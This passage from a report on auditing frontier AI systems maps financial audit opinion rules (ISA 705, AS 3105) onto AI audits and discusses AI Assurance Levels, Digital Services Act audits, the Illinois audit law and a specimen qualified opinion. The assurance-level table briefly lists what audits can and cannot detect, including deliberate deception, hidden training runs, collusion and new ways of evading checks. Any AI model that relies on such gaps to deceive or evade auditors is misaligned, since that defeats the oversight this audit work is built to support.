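0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 per cent.

An auditor who receives only extracts the company chose might miss 70 per cent of the remaining faults, which raises the result to 14 per cent. The auditor cannot change the first two numbers, so a higher assurance level requires better evidence. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the three numbers for AI systems, so the calculation is more useful for comparing gaps in the evidence than for putting a number in an opinion.

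### When evidence is missing

When international auditors cannot give a clean opinion, they follow *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, publishes. Under ISA 705, the type of opinion depends on whether the auditor has found an error or merely lacks evidence, and on how far the effects could spread.

| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
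|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An error is material if it could affect readers' decisions. It is pervasive if it extends beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding. A qualified opinion holds except for a named matter. An auditor gives an adverse opinion after concluding that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when unable to tell whether they are. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish edition, keeps the same two grounds for departing from a clean opinion.

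The same rule works for AI audits. If an auditor is reporting on a month of logs and one day is missing, a qualified opinion may be enough. An auditor who has seen no training records should disclaim an opinion on whether a company trained its model as described. An adverse opinion would need evidence that the company's claim is false, such as a log showing that it trained on data it said it had removed.

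Missing evidence does not always require a qualified opinion. Under ISA 705, being unable to carry out one procedure is not a scope limitation if another procedure provides enough evidence. For instance, an auditor who cannot see an AI agent's payment log may be able to confirm a payment from the bank statement.

If management refuses access after the audit has begun, the auditor must first ask it to reconsider, then tell the board and look for other evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw, or disclaim an opinion if withdrawal is impracticable. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) sets similar rules in the United States and adds that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client has significantly restricted the audit.

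Both standards require an auditor who qualifies an opinion to use the words "except for", and reject "subject to" as too weak. Under AS 3105, the exception must also concern the possible effects of the missing evidence, not the restriction on the auditor's access. An AI auditor should therefore write "except for the possible effects of any copyrighted books in the training data, which we did not see" rather than "except that we did not see the training data", so that readers know what could be wrong and don't have to work out why the missing data matters.

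Under AS 3105, an auditor may also have to qualify or disclaim an opinion when a company's retention policy has left no records to examine, just as if the company had refused to provide them. An AI company that deletes full prompts after a week therefore cannot expect a clean opinion on the prompts its model received a month ago.

Two further rules stop auditors from softening a bad result. An auditor who has found serious errors must not disclaim an opinion to avoid reporting them. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole must not praise individual items in them, because the praise may lead readers to overlook the disclaimer. Similarly, an AI auditor who cannot say whether a model is safe should be careful about praising its refusals.

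Auditors can agree to examine something narrow. Under AS 3105, financial auditors can report on a balance sheet alone, and this is not a scope limitation if they have all the access they need. An AI auditor can likewise agree at the start to report only on how often a model refused requests last month. Narrowing the subject after a company has denied access is different, because readers may never learn that access was denied.

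### Holding a refusal against the company

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes go to arbitration. They describe this as consistent with the auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105.

The standards support only part of this proposal. Under ISA 705, restrictions by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk, so an auditor may treat a refusal as a warning sign. But neither standard lets an auditor issue an adverse opinion because of a refusal. If an "adverse inference" means concluding that the company's claim is false, the proposal goes well beyond both standards.

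A company's refusal to give auditors access is stronger evidence of a fault when companies without faults rarely refuse. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies have a serious fault, and that 60 per cent of these refuse access to the relevant records. If 30 per cent of the others also refuse, because the records contain trade secrets, a company that refuses has a 33 per cent chance of having a fault. If only 5 per cent of the others refuse, the chance is 75 per cent. Brundage and colleagues are therefore right to treat the justification for a refusal as central, although even a 75 per cent chance of a fault is weak support for stating that a company's claim is false.

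The best argument for penalizing refused access with more than a disclaimer is that a company with damaging records will prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion. If refusal leads only to a disclaimer, the company has a reason to refuse. In financial auditing, a disclaimer can be costly when investors and lenders insist on a clean opinion, but few people yet insist on one for an AI model.

It would be better for someone other than the auditor to penalize a company for withholding evidence. The auditor would disclaim an opinion, describe what the company refused to provide and assess its reasons. A regulator or customer could then treat an unjustified refusal as a failure under its own rules. Companies would gain less from refusing, and an adverse opinion would still mean that an auditor had found something wrong.

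### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to replace the two traditional levels. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are based on the assumption that significant investment begins soon.

| Level and rough cost | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
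|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: $300,000–$600,000 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate: $1 million or more | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
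| AAL-3, high: several million dollars a year | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; collusion; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high: several million dollars a year | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

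The sample conclusions broaden as the level rises. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week test through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor could confirm that the company had kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

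Auditors at AAL-1 rely heavily on written representations, which are formal statements by the company that the auditors have not checked. Brundage and colleagues say these auditors take such statements "largely at face value", and concede that some other fields would not call the work an audit. They still think this work is more informative than a company's self-assessment. At AAL-2, auditors use the company's documents to plan their work, but rely mainly on direct evidence for their conclusions.

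A sound finding about one system can also mislead readers about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen:

- The company runs riskier models that the auditor did not examine.
- Somebody changes the system prompt, filters or tools after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous when the company combines them.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

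An opinion should name the system it covers. "The company's AI is safe" is too broad for AAL-1, even if every test was sound.

According to the January timetable, AAL-2 audits should be possible by now. METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 had some features of that level, including non-public records from all four and a researcher who worked inside Anthropic for weeks. But METR still took the companies' word for important facts about training, so the assessment seems to fall between the first two levels.

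The names of assurance levels can also confuse readers. "Limited" assurance has an established meaning in other industries, but "moderate" does not, and the European definition of reasonable assurance uses the word "high". An AI auditor who gives a level should explain what it allows readers to rule out.

### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has provided the most experience so far with compulsory audits of complex online systems. The largest platforms must hire an auditor every year, and the auditor must reach a conclusion on each legal obligation with reasonable assurance. The conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor cannot reach one, the report must explain why. The company may not interfere with sampling, and the auditor must justify the size and method of each sample.

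These categories differ from those in ISA 705. A "positive with comments" conclusion still means that the company complied, so it is not a qualified opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, whereas an adverse opinion in accounting requires pervasive errors.

The strict rule for overall opinions has made them uninformative. KPMG, which also carries out such audits, covers 23 services in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, although auditors reached negative conclusions on only 6 per cent of individual obligations. Readers have to read the separate conclusions to find out which platforms have serious problems.

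Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in 2025 because the European Commission had so many open investigations of them. X's auditor reached no negative conclusions on individual obligations but gave a negative overall opinion for the same reason. In the first round of reports, KPMG also found two overall disclaimers linked to investigations.

It is hard to justify either a negative opinion or a refusal to conclude solely because an investigation is open. The Commission's rules allow a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative, and an open investigation does not prove a breach. It also doesn't necessarily deprive the auditor of evidence. AS 3105 notes that uncertainty about how a matter will turn out doesn't by itself make the evidence insufficient. An auditor who declines to conclude should say what the investigation prevented them from establishing.

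Zalando's case is closer to that of an AI auditor working from copies. KPMG reports that the fashion retailer's auditors could not reach a conclusion on some obligations because they had too little evidence. They also never found the company's internal controls strong enough to rely on alone for an opinion, so they had to test compliance directly.

Companies also help decide what counts as compliance. Zalando's audit report lists interpreting unclear requirements and developing benchmarks among the company's responsibilities. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) highlights such benchmarks in the first round of reports. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework is in a similar position, so an auditor who concludes that it complied should say who wrote the framework and whether the auditor thought it adequate.

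Even a careful opinion can lose its qualifications when a company summarises it. Meta's public summary of its first audit counted only the 54 provisions on which the auditor reached a conclusion (Meta, 2024). The count is accurate, but a reader of the summary cannot tell how much the auditor was unable to judge.

### Disclosing access and redactions

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting the context of an AI evaluation. Each report would describe the auditors, their access and resources, the scope, the methods, the safeguards on the process, and any review of the work. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. When an audit uses copies, auditors should also state in their description of access who selected each copy and from what larger set.

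Readers also need to know what the company removed from the report. For the Hugging Face report, METR and OpenAI agreed on how to describe individual redactions in the text. In its opening statement, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else "important to our conclusions", which covers any redactions that the two could not agree on how to describe. This is reassuring only because METR could have written a less favourable statement.

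A reader with a different question, such as how well OpenAI's security team responded, can't tell whether OpenAI redacted anything relevant to that question. An auditor could help by also giving the number of redactions and the general subject of each.

AS 3105 makes the auditor responsible for describing an audit's limits and does not allow the company to explain the scope in its own notes. An AI auditor can follow this rule by securing, before the work begins, the right to describe refusals and redactions in general terms. METR obtained a similar right from OpenAI.

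### The legal position in the United States

Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls under the White House accord are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the six companies' deadline for hiring external auditors. Until the standards exist, an auditor can describe a company's controls and test whether they work, but cannot say they meet the accord's requirements.

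Illinois has made audits compulsory. Its Senate Bill 315 became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out the terms, although the signed Act may differ in detail:

- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.
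- The developer may make the auditor work on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying, keeping or removing materials.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describes any material deviations, the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed.
- The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
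- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks and public reports. A developer could pass it with a weak framework, so "substantially complied" does not mean its models are safe. The amendment does not specify an assurance level, though it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

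The restrictions on copying make an audit harder to review later. An auditor might read 200 internal emails on the developer's premises and leave with handwritten notes. Those notes are derived artefacts, and they are the only record outside the company of what the auditor saw. The public is further from the evidence, because it sees a redacted copy of a report based on those notes.

A later reviewer could check the notes against the emails, but only if the developer still has the emails and nobody has altered them. The amendment requires the developer to keep the audit report but does not expressly require it to keep everything the auditor read. The auditor should therefore ask the developer to keep the evidence for as long as it must keep the report, and should record each file's location and hash. Because a hash is short and reveals almost nothing about a long document, a developer that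 forbids copying could still let the auditor record hashes.

### Wording for common claims

The wording an auditor can use depends on the claim and the evidence for it.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Wording that this evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a particular answer | One authentic transcript that identifies the model and date | "On 3 March, release 2.1 gave this answer to this prompt." |
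| The system rarely fails in use | A random sample that the auditor drew from a log of known completeness, and a scoring rule | "At most 0.5 per cent of logged answers in April failed, with 95 per cent confidence." |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Strong attempts to draw it out, including further training, and a measured detection rate | "We did not find the ability. The same tests found it in nine of ten models known to have it." |
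| The service runs the tested model | Comparisons with trusted weights throughout the period, or hardware attestation | "On these dates, we found no difference large enough for our test to detect." |
| The developer left certain data out of training | The data files and filtering logs, and evidence that this run used them | "We searched the data for the declared run and found no such documents." |
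| The developer made no other large training runs | A full account of its computing, checked against records it does not control | "These records leave no room for another run above the agreed size." |
| The company followed its release procedure | Dated approvals and test records that the auditor chose | "For this release, the records show that staff completed each step before launch." |
| A fact that the auditor could not check | A written representation | "The developer states this. We did not verify it." |
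| The system is safe | An agreed standard, and evidence for every part of it | "The system met the named standard on these dates." Without such a standard, no opinion. |

### A specimen opinion

In the opening example, the board asked whether the deployed model was safe and whether the developer had trained it as described. Suppose the board and the auditor also agreed at the start on a third, narrower question: how often in April 2026 the developer's API gave customers usable instructions for making a weapon. The invented opinion below puts the two disclaimers first so that the narrower finding does not overshadow them.

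| Draft that claims too much | Corrected opinion |
|---|---|
| "We audited the model and found it safe." | "We do not express an opinion on whether the deployed system is safe. We could not query it, and our other evidence covers only a small part of that question." |
| "The developer trained the model as its system card describes." | "We do not express an opinion on how the developer trained the model, because it refused us the training records." |
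| "We reviewed hundreds of answers, and the model refused every dangerous request." | "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of 4,000 requests missing from the log, at most 0.5 per cent of the API's answers to billed requests in April 2026 gave usable instructions for making a weapon (95 per cent confidence)." |
| "Customers can rely on the model's safeguards." | "This finding concerns April 2026 and is not a forecast." |

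The corrected opinion then gives its basis:

> The developer gave us version 1.3 of its system card, 300 saved answers and an export of its API log for 1 to 30 April 2026. Its safety staff chose the 300 answers and did not tell us how many they chose from, so we drew no conclusion about rates from them. Its engineers wrote and ran the query that produced the export. The export contains 996,000 requests, but the developer's billing company told us directly that it had charged customers for 1,000,000, so 4,000 are missing. We compared 600 random entries from the export with the original log on the developer's premises, and all of them matched. Two specialists read the answers in those entries and found no usable instructions for making a weapon. Our upper limit on the share of answers containing such instructions is 0.5 per cent, or 0.9 per cent if all 4,000 missing answers contained them.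 The developer states that release 2.1 produced every answer in the log and that nobody changed the system prompt or filters during April, but we did not verify these statements. The developer refused to let us query release 2.1 and gave no reason. To protect trade secrets, it also refused to let us inspect the training data, filtering logs and run records, even when we offered to do so on its premises. We could take notes on the original log but could not copy it. The developer has agreed to keep the log until April 2031, and we hold its hash. This opinion does not apply to the service after the developer replaces release 2.1, changes its system prompt, filters or tools, or reports a serious safety incident. We will withdraw the opinion if we learn that somebody altered the log or that another model produced some of the answers.

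The 4,000 missing requests are material because they could nearly double the upper limit. Even in the worst case the limit stays below 1 per cent, so they are not pervasive and a qualified opinion is appropriate. If 200,000 requests were missing, the worst case would be above 20 per cent and the auditor should disclaim an opinion on the third question too.

An upper limit of 0.5 per cent on the rate of dangerous answers would still allow about 5,000 of them in a month with a million requests. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the auditor would need a random sample of about 300,000 answers with no dangerous ones, and checking that many would require an automated screen with a known detection rate. Query access would help more, because the auditor could send requests that real attackers might use.

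### The objection that qualified opinions are useless

A board that receives this opinion may complain that the auditor answered neither of its two questions. Customers may not read past the first line. An auditor that attaches twenty warnings to every finding may be protecting itself more than informing anyone, and readers have good reason to skip warnings that appear in every report.

But a clean opinion on the same evidence would do harm if it led the board to make the wrong decision. As the earlier example of 1,000 systems showed, the chance of a serious fault can be too high to justify release even when an extract chosen by the company is clean. Reporting "We found no problems" would encourage the board to release the system. If the auditor instead issues a disclaimer that names the missing evidence, the board knows what to ask for next. Here, it could order its own staff to give the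 auditor query access.

Auditors can also keep qualifications short by leaving out of the opinion any gap that another procedure has filled, and by moving details that could not affect the reader's decision to an appendix. For each gap that remains, they should say how much it could change the result, as the specimen does with the missing requests. "The limit could be 0.9 per cent instead of 0.5" gives a reader much more to act on than "our work had inherent limitations".

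Clear wording won't help if companies can replace auditors who use it. FTI Consulting was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients in the first round of European audits. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. The Illinois amendment would not prevent this, because it lets the developer choose its auditor, though it forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They would also require somebody other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.
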